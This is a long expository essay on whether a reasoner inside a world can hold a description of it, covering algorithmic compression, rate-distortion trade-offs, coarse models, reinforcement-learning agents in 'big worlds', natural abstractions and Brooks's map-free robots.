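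The essential advantage for a predictor seems to be having no effect on events. Suppose an intellect outside the world, with endless storage, tells the box "green". The box flashes red, just as it would for an oracle inside the world. The intellect may have known that the box would flash red, but if it had told the box "red", it would have been wrong.

The facts that a perfect predictor predicts must therefore not depend on its answers. A predictor inside the world can meet this condition for eclipses and many other things, but not for everything, because its own answers are among the facts. Izolda Takács argues that an all-knowing predictor could not exist "even in a Platonic sense", but her paradox concerns a physical agent predicting itself. An intellect with no place in the world and no influence on it is not such an agent. It could know everything that happens in the world, but it could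 never tell anyone there, because its reply would be an event in the world.

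## The view that a short description can hold a regular world

The counting proof covers every state a world could be in, but a reasoner lives in only one world, which may be unusually regular. In a deterministic world, the laws and the starting state fix everything that happens. If both are simple, writing them down might take only a few pages, which would easily fit inside that world.

In *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything* (1997), Schmidhuber imagines a "Great Programmer" whose computer runs every universe that a program can generate. Each universe moves forward in separate time steps, and a finite number of bits describes its state at each step. To generate a universe with laws, the programmer needs only its first state and the rule for computing each state from the one before. Schmidhuber thinks we live in one of the few highly regular universes, where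 every electron appears to behave the same way and dropped bread regularly hits the floor.

Tegmark develops the same idea with more physics in *Does the universe in fact contain almost no information?* (1996). The paper compares the universe to a picture of the Mandelbrot set, which is endlessly intricate but has a very short definition. A number c belongs to the set if z never runs off to infinity when it starts at 0 and is repeatedly replaced with z² + c. Tegmark argues that the universe may be just as simple underneath, which would give people a slight hope of understanding it.

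Demski and Garrabrant state the storage argument strongly, but they concede in their MIRI essay that a small agent might know the true physics and initial conditions of its world.

### A regular row

Four memory cells are enough to describe the 12-cell world if every row consists of the same four digits written three times, as in 01100110 0110. Whether this pattern lasts depends on the law. The original law breaks it after one tick, because it moves the outer digits but doesn't change the memory.

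Suppose instead that all 12 digits move one cell to the right at each tick, with the digit in cell 12 moving to cell 1. The row then becomes 0011 0011 0011. The digits in the memory have changed, but writing them three times still gives the whole row. A row that starts with a repeating block of four digits will always have one, so the description stays correct without anyone updating it. But the new law also allows the 4,080 rows that lack this repetition. The regularity comes from how the row began, so the view depends on a simple beginning as well as simple laws.

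The original law also permits a short description, as long as it includes the time. The starting digits take four bits. The outer cells return to their starting pattern at least every four ticks, so the position in this cycle takes two more. These six bits are enough to give the state at any moment. They are half the size of the row, but more than the memory can hold. Starting from the 16 regular rows, this world passes through 54 different states, and no decoder for a four-cell memory is right in more than 16 of them.

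### How slowly the description grows

Similar reasoning applies to any deterministic world with separate states and time steps. Let s₀ be the first state and sₜ the state after t ticks. One program that prints sₜ contains a description of the law, a description of s₀, the number t and a fixed instruction to apply the law t times. The shortest program for sₜ cannot be longer than this one, so

K(sₜ) ≤ K(law) + K(s₀) + K(t) + c,

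where c is the length of the fixed instruction and depends on neither t nor the size of the world. Janzing, Chaves and Schölkopf (2015), in *Algorithmic independence of initial condition and dynamical law*, note that when both the law and the start are simple, describing sₜ essentially comes down to describing t. The number of bits this takes grows only with the logarithm of t.

Ebtekar and Hutter (2023), in *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics*, calculate how many bits it takes to state the time in our universe. The universe's age is less than 2²⁰³ Planck times, each about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds. Stating any whole number below 2²⁰³ takes fewer than 219 bits, about as many as 27 letters of ordinary computer text.

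If the law is reversible, so that no two states lead to the same next state, it also limits how far the state's complexity can fall. *Second Thoughts on the Second Law* (2018) explains that anyone who has sₜ and t can recover s₀ by trying possible beginnings until one leads to sₜ. The complexity can therefore fall by no more than the number of bits needed to state t. A world that began in a scrambled state will stay almost as hard to describe, even if its law is very simple.

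Much therefore depends on how the universe began. Tegmark assumes that the early universe was so symmetrical that a short description covers it, perhaps something like the vacuum state of a future theory of physics. *Anthropic Selection for a Low-Entropy Past* (2024) argues that the length of this description does not grow with the size of the universe. The argument assumes that a single method of fixed length can compute entropy for universes of any size, and someone who doubts the conclusion may also doubt this assumption. Another difficulty arises if positions are real numbers with endless digits. Calude, Campbell and colleagues point out in *Strong Determinism vs. Computability* that almost every such number is incompressible, so a simple beginning would be a very special one.

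The bound may seem to conflict with the second law of thermodynamics, under which the entropy of an isolated system tends to rise. Ebtekar (2021), in *Information dynamics and the arrow of time*, puts the entropy of a typical large-scale system above 10²³ bits, but the time since the big bang adds fewer than 219 bits to the description.

Janzing and colleagues illustrate the difference with particles that fill a rectangular block in the corner of an otherwise empty grid. If the grid has 1,000 × 1,000 cells and the block 100 × 100, the block's width and height take about 13 bits to state, while a typical pattern of full and empty cells takes about a million. After the particles spread out, a huge number of arrangements look like the new one, so its Boltzmann entropy is high. But "start with the block and apply the law t times" still describes this particular arrangement. Ebtekar and Hutter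 note that Boltzmann entropy sets only an upper limit on algorithmic complexity, because a state may have structure that the coarse description leaves out.

Ebtekar and Hutter also prove a version of the second law in which algorithmic complexity itself can rise substantially. In their models, a coarse-graining groups detailed states into cells, and the details inside a cell act like coin tosses that decide which cell comes next. They conclude that a large rise requires this randomness, because no deterministic law that people could feasibly write down would produce such a rise. A defender of the short description therefore has to say that the fine details of the beginning were also simple, and that the apparent coin tosses follow from a short rule.

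It is hard to see how anyone could disprove this. Nobody can compute a large lower limit on K for any particular string. If some procedure could certify that strings were complex, a short program could search for a string certified to need a million bits and print it. That program would then be a short description of the string, which contradicts the certification. So data that look random may always have a short description that nobody has found.

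### Which worlds compression helps with

Most strings have no description much shorter than themselves. A program that describes an n-bit string and is more than k bits shorter than it must have fewer than n − k bits. There are at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ − 1 such programs, and each prints at most one string. So fewer than one in 2ᵏ of all n-bit strings can be shortened by more than k bits. For k = 20, that is fewer than one in a million.

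Schmidhuber does the same count for the histories of universes and concludes that almost all of them are incompressible. He accepts that short descriptions exist only in rare cases and thinks our universe is one of them.

For the 12-cell row, this kind of count gives the same limit as the counting proof, and changing the decoder only changes which rows are left out. Compression therefore answers the claim that our world cannot be encoded in a part of itself, but not the claim that an arbitrary world cannot. It would be little help to an engineer who had to build the memory before learning which world it would go into.

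Even the claim that our own world has a short description needs some limit on the choice of decoder. For any world, however scrambled, there is a decoder that turns the single digit 1 into a complete description of it, as Weaver's relay did with the Bible. Ebtekar and Hutter suggest using only computers with a physically small working part, which would have no room for a very long built-in text. Even if a program translating between two such computers were 12 gibibytes long, or about 10¹¹ bits, the difference in complexity would be tiny compared with 10²³ bits. They have not yet made this argument rigorous, but it gives the claim a meaning that doesn't depend on a conveniently chosen language.

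### The time needed to unpack a description

Algorithmic complexity measures the length of a program, not how long it runs. Tegmark says that even a prohibitive running time is irrelevant to his argument, but running time matters to a reasoner who wants to know something before it happens.

*Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011) describes Charles Bennett's "logical depth" as roughly the time a universal computer needs to generate a string from its shortest description. The exact definition also allows slightly longer programs, so a string isn't deep just because its shortest program takes a million years longer than a program with one more bit. A million zeros have little depth for their length, because a short program prints them quickly. The record of a million coin tosses is also shallow, because its shortest program more or less contains the record and copies it out.

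*Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) recounts an example of a number that has a short description but is harder to compute. The number 2¹³⁶ + 1 has a short description and is easy to compute, while a random number of the same size has no short description. "The largest prime factor of 2¹³⁶ + 1" is also a short description of a number, but working out that number's digits means factoring a 41-digit number.

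The 12-cell row is easy to unpack because it repeats, so a little arithmetic gives its state after a million ticks. Other laws may have no such shortcut. Finding the state after t ticks would then require working through all t of them, and the description would take about as long to unpack as the world takes to run. Calude and colleagues prove that no universal computer can reproduce every computation faster than the original. If one could, it could also speed up its own fastest program for some output, which is impossible.

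Unpacking the description also takes memory. A program that steps through the world's history normally stores each whole state while computing the next, and the whole state doesn't fit in the reasoner's memory. The reasoner could save memory by computing one cell at a time. Suppose that each cell's next digit depends on its own digit and those of its two neighbours. To find one cell's digit after t ticks, the reasoner needs the digits of three cells from the previous tick, each of which depends on three from the tick before, and so on back to the start. Working through them one by one takes memory that grows with t and hardly depends on the width of the world. But it also takes about 3ᵗ look-ups, which for 100 ticks is roughly 5 × 10⁴⁷.

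The world can become more complex for a reasoner with limited time, even if K hardly changes. Ebtekar mentions a version of algorithmic complexity that considers only programs that finish within a set time. If the law is slow to compute, this time-limited complexity may rise as the world runs, because the program that simulates the world from its beginning no longer finishes in time. He leaves the rigorous study of this effect to future work.

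A defender can accept all this and say that storing a description and working out its consequences are separate abilities. The small agent that Demski and Garrabrant describe can store a correct description of her world but can work out very little of what follows from it. They add that a Bayesian reasoner is supposed to know everything that follows from its beliefs, so in that sense the agent does not know her world.

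### Random outcomes and the reasoner's own place

The bound on K(sₜ) assumes that each state determines the next. But in the usual account of quantum mechanics, nothing beforehand determines the outcome of a single measurement. In Svozil's example in *Computational universes*, an experimenter prepares an electron with its spin in one direction, measures the spin at right angles to that direction and writes down 0 or 1. Quantum theory postulates that a long series of such results is incompressible. A billion of them would add about a billion bits to the description, the same number that *Law without law* (2017) gives for a billion coin tosses. *The universe as quantum computer* (2013) proposes that such random bits explain why the universe looks so complex despite its simple laws and beginning.

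Some random events take less than one bit each to describe, on average. Schmidhuber points out that a good code uses few bits for likely outcomes and many for unlikely ones. If one of two outcomes has a probability of 99 per cent, a million independent events take only about 81,000 bits. But the description still grows in proportion to the number of events, while in a deterministic world it need only grow with the logarithm of that number. *Causality* (2016) suggests using this difference to tell deterministic worlds from indeterministic ones, although the test would be hard to carry out because lower limits on K can't be computed.

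Schmidhuber also suggests that quantum noise might come from a short program that nobody has found. *Complex worlds from simple rules?* argues against this using entangled particles, whose measured properties stay correlated however far apart they are. If the measurement records were too simple, observers could use them to send messages faster than light. The paper concludes that the universe we observe cannot have developed from a simple beginning by simple deterministic rules unless such messages are possible. Schmidhuber could perhaps reply that sending a message would require knowing the hidden rule, so a rule that nobody can discover would not allow anyone to send one.

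Tegmark avoids randomness by adopting Hugh Everett's interpretation of quantum mechanics. The wave function, the theory's description of a system, covers every possible outcome and changes deterministically under the Schrödinger equation. On Everett's view, all of these outcomes occur, in separate branches. In Tegmark's example, a woman called Angélica measures the spins of n silver atoms, and the wave function then contains a version of her for each of the 2ⁿ possible lists of results. The initial state and the law are enough to describe all the versions together, but describing the list that one Angélica sees generally takes about n bits.

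Tegmark thinks the same thing happened to the universe as a whole. Gravity amplified tiny quantum fluctuations, so that the Earth formed in one place in one branch and a metre further north in another. All the branches together remain simple, and the complexity is in the single branch that each observer sees. He admits that this argument fails if the wave function collapses to one outcome, since each spin measurement would then add one bit to the description.

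Ćirković, in *Is the Universe Really So Simple?*, adds that the argument fails if black holes destroy information, and that any communication between branches would weaken it. He also objects that physics deals with the information people can observe in their own branch, which the argument does not reduce.

In the 12-cell world, a very short program can print all 4,096 possible rows in order, so the complete list is easier to describe than most of the rows in it. Schmidhuber says the same of the set of all computable universes. But a reasoner still needs 12 bits to specify which row is the real one, as many as it takes to write the row out. Ćirković makes a similar comparison with Jorge Luis Borges's imaginary library, where a simple rule covers every possible book, although any particular book may need a very long description.

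Specifying a place in ordinary space takes far fewer bits than specifying a branch. The observable universe has a volume of about 4 × 10⁸⁰ cubic metres, so picking out one cubic metre takes about 270 bits. Adding the 219 bits for the time gives an address of about 490 bits, the length of roughly 60 characters of plain text. The branch's address is longer because it grows with each new random outcome. If Everett is right, a short description of everything may exist, but a reasoner cannot learn from it which of the many histories it is living through.

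### Finding the description

A reasoner also has to obtain the right description. In *Undecidability everywhere?*, Svozil says that a machine gets its description "passively" if an oracle or a god supplies it, and "actively" if the machine finds it by inspecting itself. The distinction goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, who studied machines that copy themselves from a blueprint they carry. A finite machine cannot contain itself as one of its own smaller parts, but it can contain a code for itself, because the code can be smaller than the machine. The machine could never be sure that a description it got passively was correct, and in general it cannot get a complete one actively.

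One reason is that inspection can change what the machine is inspecting. Svozil compares this to someone in a dark room who finds a moving ball by touching it and can then no longer measure how fast it was going.

Another reason, which applies even to an observer outside the system, is that no mechanical method can infer every rule from behaviour, as E. Mark Gold proved. Svozil explains this informally using running times. To use a method that always worked, an observer would have to watch a system until they had seen everything relevant. Among programs of up to n bits that eventually stop, the longest running time grows faster than any computable function of n, so no method can calculate how long the observer has to watch.

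Gold's theorem shows that no method works for every possible rule, but a method could still find the rules of one regular world, and physicists have found many laws of ours. Schmidhuber thinks that our universe's regular past is evidence that a short program generates it. If someone typed programs at random, any particular short program would turn up far more often than any particular long one. A history that a short program could have produced therefore probably came from one, and the future should be partly predictable too. This reasoning makes the large assumption that we can treat the universe's program as if it had been picked this way.

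Schmidhuber also notes that learning is impossible in most universes, because their pasts contain almost no information about their futures. Any reasoner that has learned something is therefore in a universe that is more likely than most to have a short description.

No program can find the shortest description of arbitrary data, but a reasoner only needs a description that is correct and short enough to store. Checking a candidate description may be harder than storing it. To compare it with observations, the reasoner has to work out what it implies, which may take too long if the world is deep. As MIRI says in its essay, a reasoner that does not know the consequences of a belief cannot tell how much credit to give it for its predictions.

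A reasoner with a small memory can have trouble checking even a simple pattern. In the regular row, a reasoner that copied cells 5 to 8 into its memory would have every digit it needed. But it could not tell that cells 1 to 4 hold the same digits without reading those cells too, and its memory would already be full. A reasoner built with the decoder "write the digits three times" would not need to check, but its builder would have needed to know the pattern already.

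## The view that a simplified model is enough

Most people who model the world don't try to describe every detail of it. They accept that a part of the world can't hold a complete description of the whole, and conclude that a reasoner should keep only the distinctions that affect its predictions and choices. *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (2026) argues that any physical agent "cannot mirror reality but must model it", because it is limited in how much it can store, how fast it can compute and how much it can take in from its surroundings.

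*Choice at Finite Capacity* (2026) defines an agent as a channel that can carry only a limited amount of information. Every real agent falls between two extremes. An agent with almost no capacity acts from habit whatever its circumstances, while one with unlimited capacity would always choose the best option, like the perfectly rational consumer in economics textbooks.

The counting proof does not establish how accurate a description can be with a given amount of memory if the description may get some cells wrong.

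### Exchanging bits for accuracy

Rate-distortion theory, which Shannon began in his 1948 paper, calculates the fewest bits that can describe something to within a given error. The standard example is a quantity that follows a bell curve, or normal distribution. If D is the average squared error that the user will accept, the minimum number of bits per value is

R(D) = ½ log₂(variance / D),

as long as D is no larger than the variance.

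Suppose noon temperatures in a town follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 degrees, so the variance is 64. For a typical error of 1 degree, D is 1 and each temperature takes ½ log₂ 64 = 3 bits. For a typical error of half a degree, D is 0.25 and each temperature takes 4 bits. Every extra bit halves the typical error. With no bits, the reasoner can guess the long-run average and will typically be wrong by 8 degrees. An error of zero would take infinitely many bits. These figures are averages for many temperatures encoded together, and encoding a single temperature on its own takes somewhat more.

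The same exchange is possible in the 12-cell row. Suppose cells 1 to 8 hold random digits and the reasoner has four memory cells. If it copies cells 1 to 4 and guesses the others, it gets six of the eight right on average. A better method uses 16 of the 128 possible patterns of seven digits, chosen by the mathematician Richard Hamming so that every pattern differs from one of the 16 in at most one place. The reasoner's memory has 16 possible states, so it can record which of these patterns is closest to cells 1 to 7. The reasoner then makes at most one mistake in those cells and guesses cell 8, which gives it about 6.6 correct digits on average. It still gets all eight right for only 16 of the 256 patterns, the most that the counting proof allows. In a very long row of random digits, a reasoner with a memory half as large as the part it describes can get about 89 per cent of the digits right.

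Someone has to decide which errors count. Hamming's method weights a mistake in any of the first seven cells equally, but if only cell 3 matters, one memory cell can record it without error.

### When a coarse model can run by itself

A good record of the present is not always enough to predict the future. To run a coarse model without going back to the details, a reasoner needs the present coarse state to determine the next one. Let f(x) be the coarse description of a detailed state x, and let T(x) be the detailed state one tick later. Whenever f(x) = f(y), f(T(x)) must equal f(T(y)), so that two states that look alike now still look alike after a tick. If the law involves chance, two states that look alike now must give the same probabilities for the next coarse state.

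Under the row's original law, which moves the outer digits one cell to the right, the number of 1s in cells 1 to 8 meets this condition because it never changes. The number of 1s in cells 1 to 4 doesn't meet the condition, because two patterns with the same count can have different counts a tick later. For example, 10000000 and 00010000 both have one 1 in their first four cells. After one tick, the first becomes 01000000, which still has one there, and the second becomes 00001000, which has none.

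The pressure and temperature of a gas very nearly meet the condition. A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, but an engineer can ignore their individual positions. If a piston slowly halves the volume of air in an insulated cylinder, starting at 300 kelvin and one atmosphere, the temperature rises to about 396 kelvin and the pressure to about 2.6 atmospheres. The engineer can calculate both from the starting values and the change in volume. A few arrangements of the molecules would behave differently, for example if most were about to rush into one corner, but they are so rare that nobody expects to see one. If the piston slams down, however, the pressure differs from place to place for a while, and a single number no longer describes it.

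A country's average temperature on one day does not determine its average on the next. Two days can have the same average, but if a cold front is approaching the coast on only one of them, the averages on the following days will differ. Forecasters improve their models by adding wind, humidity and pressure at many places, which takes more memory.

A coarse model can correctly predict its own next state and still be useless. If it treats all states of the world as the same, its predictions are always correct, but it can't be used to answer any questions. A reasoner needs a model that both runs by itself and keeps the facts the reasoner cares about.

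Simplified models may not exist for everything. In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, Wolfram associates concepts with "pockets of reducibility", parts of the world's behaviour that someone can predict without working through every step. A general concept such as "big cats" is useful if some statements hold for all big cats. He thinks these pockets form networks, which can themselves be impossible to work out without going through every step.

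### Agents smaller than their worlds

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. Researchers have often tested such agents in worlds much smaller than the agents. *Forager* (Tang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) points out that a standard set of Atari games needs only 128 bytes of working memory, while DQN, an early program that learned to play them, has more than 1.7 million adjustable numbers.

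*Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (Dong, Van Roy and Zhou, 2021) studies an agent in a world of any complexity. The agent cannot keep its whole history, so it keeps a summary, which it updates after each step. For each combination of summary and action, it stores an estimate of future reward. The estimates start high, which leads the agent to try actions it knows little about.

Two different histories may produce the same summary even though an action would lead to more reward after one than after the other. Dong and colleagues call the largest such difference the summary's distortion. They prove that the gap between the agent's average reward per step and the best possible eventually shrinks to at most four times the distortion. In some worlds, even the best policy based on the summary falls short by at least the distortion. The time the agent needs depends on the number of possible summaries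 and actions and on how long it takes to judge the best policy that uses the summary, but not on the complexity of the world.

Their example is a service station where the agent's summary is a single bit recording whether a customer is present. Each customer pays a dollar on arrival. Fast service costs 50 cents per time step, while slow service is free but has a one-in-two chance of finishing at each step. Slow service also damages the station's reputation, because the arrival rate depends on the longest service time among the last dozen customers. The best policy is always to serve fast, which earns 50 cents per step. Two simpler agents never gave up slow service. The agent with the one-bit summary did better on average over two hundred simulations, because it learned that its choices affected later arrivals. Its only record of the station's reputation was in its estimates of future reward.

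Even with zero distortion, the theorem's upper bound on the agent's shortfall shrinks so slowly that halving it can take about 32 times as long. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, so if the distortion is a quarter or more, the theorem allows any possible loss. The designer also has to choose in advance how the agent summarises its history. The world's size alone does not prevent an agent from doing well, but the agent needs a good summary, which the theorem does not provide.

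Khurram Javed, then a doctoral student at the University of Alberta, presented the big world hypothesis in a 2023 talk. According to a notice from the Canadian AI institute Amii, *AI Seminar Series 2023 Khurram Javed* (2023), the hypothesis is that for many problems the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent. Such an agent could not represent the best policy even with unlimited data. Javed and the computer scientist Richard Sutton set out the hypothesis in a 2024 paper.

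Javed concluded that agents in big worlds should use algorithms that need little computation and keep learning. Such an agent can hold only the knowledge it currently needs, as a traveller with room for one map can carry the map of the current city and swap it on reaching the next. Researchers call this tracking. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026) contrasts tracking with memorising, and measures a learner's errors as they happen instead of how much it later forgets. It finds that the balance between retaining old knowledge and adapting to new tasks depends on how long the tasks last.

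Tang and colleagues tested tracking in a grid world where an agent collects mushrooms and avoids poisonous ones. The agent sees only nearby cells, and the edges of the grid join up, so it can walk in one direction forever. Popular deep-learning agents either failed to keep learning or settled on a fixed, mediocre routine. Some methods for keeping a network able to learn helped with that problem but did little about the parts of the world the agent couldn't see. Agents with some memory of past observations tracked the changes better, though they did worse than the search methods used for comparison. An agent in a big world therefore seems to need both a useful record of its past and the ability to keep learning.

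### An agent made of the world's own cells

Earlier work on big worlds usually made the agent small by setting fixed limits on its memory or computing power. Lewandowski and colleagues instead treat the agent as small because it is part of the world. They call worlds like the Game of Life "universal-local environments", because they can carry out any computation and each cell responds only to nearby cells. In the Game of Life, a cell's next state depends on its own current state and those of its eight neighbours. Predicting a cell's state ten steps ahead can therefore require the states of 441 cells, and predicting it a hundred steps ahead can require 40,401.

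The agent is a finite patch of cells that acts as an automaton, a machine with a finite number of internal states that takes inputs, updates its state and produces outputs. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that such an automaton is equivalent to an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent that sees only part of an infinite world.

Their proof that capacity limits every such agent uses the fact that an automaton left to itself must eventually return to an earlier internal state and then repeat. It therefore cannot produce a pattern whose period is longer than its number of states. A larger automaton can produce patterns with longer periods, but some periods will always be too long for it. The agent also cannot be arbitrarily small, so it cannot examine the world at the finest scale, and the world may need several ticks to carry out one of the agent's steps.

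The exact definition of interactivity, the goal they give the agent, is

K(future) − K(future | past).

Here "future" is the agent's next inputs and outputs over some period, "past" is its earlier ones, and K(a | b) is the length of the shortest program that outputs a when given b. An agent that always does the same thing scores close to zero because its future is simple. One that acts at random also scores close to zero, because its past doesn't help predict its future. A high score requires complex behaviour that the past makes predictable. The highest score an agent can reach is between a fixed fraction of its capacity and its full capacity, give or take a constant.

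Since nobody can compute K in general, the experiment used prediction errors instead. The agent had a predictor of its own future behaviour. The agent's score was the error of a frozen copy of the predictor minus the error of a copy that kept learning. To score well, the agent had to do things it could not yet predict but could learn to predict.

Lewandowski and colleagues ran an experiment with no outside world. The agent's only input was its own previous action, a list of 1,000 numbers, and it planned ten steps ahead. The researchers compared two kinds of network for choosing actions, each with up to four layers. The linear network only scaled and added its inputs. The nonlinear network also set negative numbers to zero between layers, which lets a network represent many more functions. The linear network maintained its score and produced wave-like actions whose pattern changed over time.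 The nonlinear network's score collapsed, and its actions had no predictable structure.

Adding layers to the linear network raised its score considerably, while widening it helped only slightly. Stacked linear layers can't compute anything that a single linear layer can't, so the extra depth probably helped by letting the network change more quickly. The nonlinear network may also have failed partly because of the training method. Training a four-layer network through ten planned steps resembles training one with 40 layers, which Lewandowski and colleagues say can be unstable. The experiment tests whether networks can keep adapting and gives no evidence about how well a small agent can model a large world.

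### Whether the world supplies its own summaries

A reasoner could choose its summaries more easily if most details of a system made no difference elsewhere. The AI researcher John Wentworth argues that this is usually true. One of his examples, in *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, is a gas. A full description would list numbers for every molecule, but only a few numbers matter far away: the gas's pressure, volume, amount and temperature, which are related by the equation PV = nRT, where R is a constant.

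His "natural abstraction" hypothesis is that only a small part of the information about a system is relevant far away from it, and that many kinds of mind, including people and AI systems, will learn roughly the same summaries.

Wentworth's slides support the first claim with a list of numbers measuring how strongly variables vary together, one for each independent pattern. The largest is about 598,000, the second is 121, and the next three are all below 0.2. If these were the variances of separate, normally distributed quantities, recording each with an average squared error of 1 would take about 9.6 bits for the first, 3.5 for the second and none for the others. The drop is large, but it comes from one example that Wentworth chose.

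A more general argument is his "telephone theorem", named after the game in which people whisper a message along a line. Each person can lose information about the original message but can't restore it, so the amount that survives never rises. Since it can't fall below zero either, it must level off. Far down the line, what is left passes from person to person with almost no loss. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) gives a formal proof and criticises the research programme's progress and methods.

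The theorem does not establish how much detail survives. Under the original law of the 12-cell row, a digit in cell 1 reaches cell 8 unchanged after seven ticks, and the digits behind it follow in order, so a distant observer who keeps watching receives every detail. The first claim therefore depends on the world's physics. It fits a gas, where collisions scramble the details, better than a row that passes them on intact.

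Wentworth and Lorell (2025) address the second claim in *Natural Latents*. They consider two Bayesian agents who make the same predictions but explain them with different hidden quantities, and ask when one agent's quantity must be a function of the other's. Their answer uses quantities that account for everything the parts of a system have in common and can be worked out from any one part. For example, if the parts are two long series of tosses of the same coin, the coin's bias is such a quantity. Once someone knows the bias, seeing one series doesn't help them predict the other, and either series is enough to estimate the bias. They prove that such quantities translate between agents, even if the conditions hold only approximately, and that no more general conditions guarantee translation without further assumptions. They don't prove that the things people talk about meet these conditions.

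People's concepts also differ. A comment under *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis Project Intro* notes that languages, cultures and academic fields produce different abstractions, even though human brains are nearly identical. A reply under *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis Project Update* offers a possible defence, that information at a distance is "more a property of the universe than of the observer". On that account, people may pick different summaries from the same available information, depending on what they need.

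AI systems often learn similar internal representations, but other critics point out that developers train them on the same human-made photographs, text and code. A fairer test would compare systems that learned from very different data at very different scales. So far, there is good evidence that some physical systems have small summaries, but much weaker evidence that all capable minds would share them.

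### Details that turn out to matter

A reasoner usually has to choose what to store before it knows which questions will come up. Suppose the reasoner in the 12-cell row has recorded that four of cells 1 to 8 hold a 1. Seventy patterns fit this record, and cell 3 holds a 1 in half of them, so the record doesn't help the reasoner answer whether cell 3 holds a 1.

Defenders reply that the reasoner can change what it records as it learns what matters. Dong and colleagues mention MuZero, a game-playing program that adjusts how it summarises the past, although their theorem does not cover this. Changing what the reasoner records helps with future observations, but it can't recover details already discarded.

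An agent with many goals also has reason to keep a model that is useful for more than one of them. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends an earlier proof that anyone who sees how a sufficiently capable agent acts on a wide range of goals can reconstruct an approximate model of its world. The model's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the depth of planning the goals require, so quadrupling the depth halves the error. Randomised agents have to represent their world too, although the model an outsider can extract from them is less accurate. The original proof assumed a finite world that the agent could see completely, so it does not show that an agent could build such a model of a world much larger than itself.

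Details left out of a simplified model can also matter later, because in an unstable system small differences grow until they affect the coarse description. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a given day ten years from now. A forecaster can instead predict the average rainfall for that month, which is much easier to estimate, give probabilities, or take new measurements before the errors become too large. None of these options helps someone who needs to know whether it will rain on that particular day.

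Small errors can lead to bad decisions even in a stable world if an agent uses its model to search for the best plan. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the second is better in the real world. If the agent can choose from all possible policies, including ones that change over time, any model that doesn't rate all policies equally either ranks them all correctly or gets some pair backwards. An agent that searches hard may then pick a plan because of the model's mistake.

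But getting a pair backwards may do very little harm. If a model predicts that one route takes 30 minutes and another 31, and the true times are the reverse, the traveller loses a minute. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore also defines a version that ignores small losses, and calculates a "safe horizon" within which an agent can plan without larger losses. The horizon is limited because errors add up. If a model's probabilities are off by at most 1 percentage point at each step, the chance that its predictions have diverged from reality is below 10 per cent after ten steps but can reach 63 per cent after a hundred.

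### Models that disagree with each other

People use several models of the same thing. A cook thinks of a pan of water as hot or cold, and a chemist may think of it as molecules. MIRI compares this to having several models of different accuracy but too little processing power to use the best one most of the time. The reasoner has to decide when to switch to a more detailed model and how to translate between models. Standard probability theory gives little guidance on either.

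The models may also contradict each other. In the coarse model of a gas, air that has spread through a box stays spread out, but in the molecular model it could all gather in the left half. With ten molecules, that happens in about one of every 1,024 random checks, so the coarse model is plainly wrong. With a litre of air, the chance is so small that the contradiction makes no practical difference.

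MIRI notes that such conflicts may be harmless, since everyone understands that high-level models are approximations, but they may also mean that one of the models needs revising. Sometimes that is the lower-level model. In 1897 the physicist Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, while many geologists thought its rocks had taken far longer to form. The geologists were right. Kelvin's calculation had left out the slow movement of hot rock inside the Earth, which carries heat towards the surface.

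A new model can also leave out something people care about, which MIRI calls an ontological crisis. The equations of physics, for example, contain particles and fields but no friends or homes. According to MIRI, people can still value friends and homes when one theory of matter replaces another, because they never defined those values in terms of particles. It is less clear what should happen to those values if the high-level model that includes friends and homes changes radically.

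## The view that a reasoner can consult the world instead of storing it

A simplified model leaves out details that may matter later. A reasoner can also save memory by looking at the details when a question comes up instead of storing them. Someone who wants to know whether the kitchen window is open can go and look, without keeping a record of every window in the house.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks made this idea famous in AI. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) wrote that "the world is its own best model" because it is always up to date and contains every detail, so a robot only has to sense the right things often enough. He was criticising researchers who wanted vision systems to turn camera images into complete symbolic descriptions for a separate program to reason about. He continued the criticism in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), which, according to Jordanous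 (2020), proposed building robots from independent layers of reactive behaviour, without explicit representations.

The psychologist Kevin O'Regan suggested in 1992 that people use the visible world as an "outside memory". He and the philosopher Alva Noë developed the idea in *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness* (2001), arguing that seeing is a way of exploring the world and does not depend on a detailed copy of it in the brain. Clark and Chalmers claim in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that a notebook can be part of the mind itself.

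### Robots that store very little

Allen, the first robot Brooks's group built this way, measured distances with sonar and tracked its movements by odometry, which usually means measuring how far the wheels have turned. Its control program had three layers.

The lowest layer kept Allen from hitting things. It treated every sonar echo as a push away from the object that returned it. The push weakened with the square of the distance, so an object twice as far away pushed a quarter as hard. Allen moved in the direction of the combined push if that push was large enough. A separate reflex stopped the robot if it was moving forward and something was right in front of it. With this layer alone, Allen sat in the middle of a room until somebody approached, and then scurried away.

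The middle layer made Allen wander by picking a random direction about every ten seconds and adding it to the pushes from obstacles. The top layer used sonar to find distant places and steered towards them. Avoiding an obstacle could turn Allen off course, so the top layer used odometry to check where the robot had gone and corrected its heading.

Allen kept track of a few things, such as its heading, but none of these layers stored a map of the room or a list of the objects in it. If somebody moves a chair into the path of a robot that steers by a stored map, the robot will hit it unless it detects the change and corrects the map. Allen has no record of where the chair used to be, and its next sonar echoes come from the chair's new position. A reading can be briefly out of date, but the next one replaces it. Allen can still make mistakes if the sonar misses something, and without a record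 it has nothing to check a bad reading against.

A later robot, Herbert, took empty drink cans from people's desks. The programs that controlled its behaviours sent each other no messages. One of them used a laser to find a can and drove the robot until its arm lined up with the can. The programs for the arm monitored the wheels and started the arm reaching when the wheels stopped. The hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers. So Herbert would also take a can that a person handed to it, although nobody had programmed it to do so.

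In Herbert, the stopped wheels replaced a message from one program to another. But wheels may stop because a can is within reach or because a wall is in the way. A robot that does not record why it stopped has to sense something else to find out.

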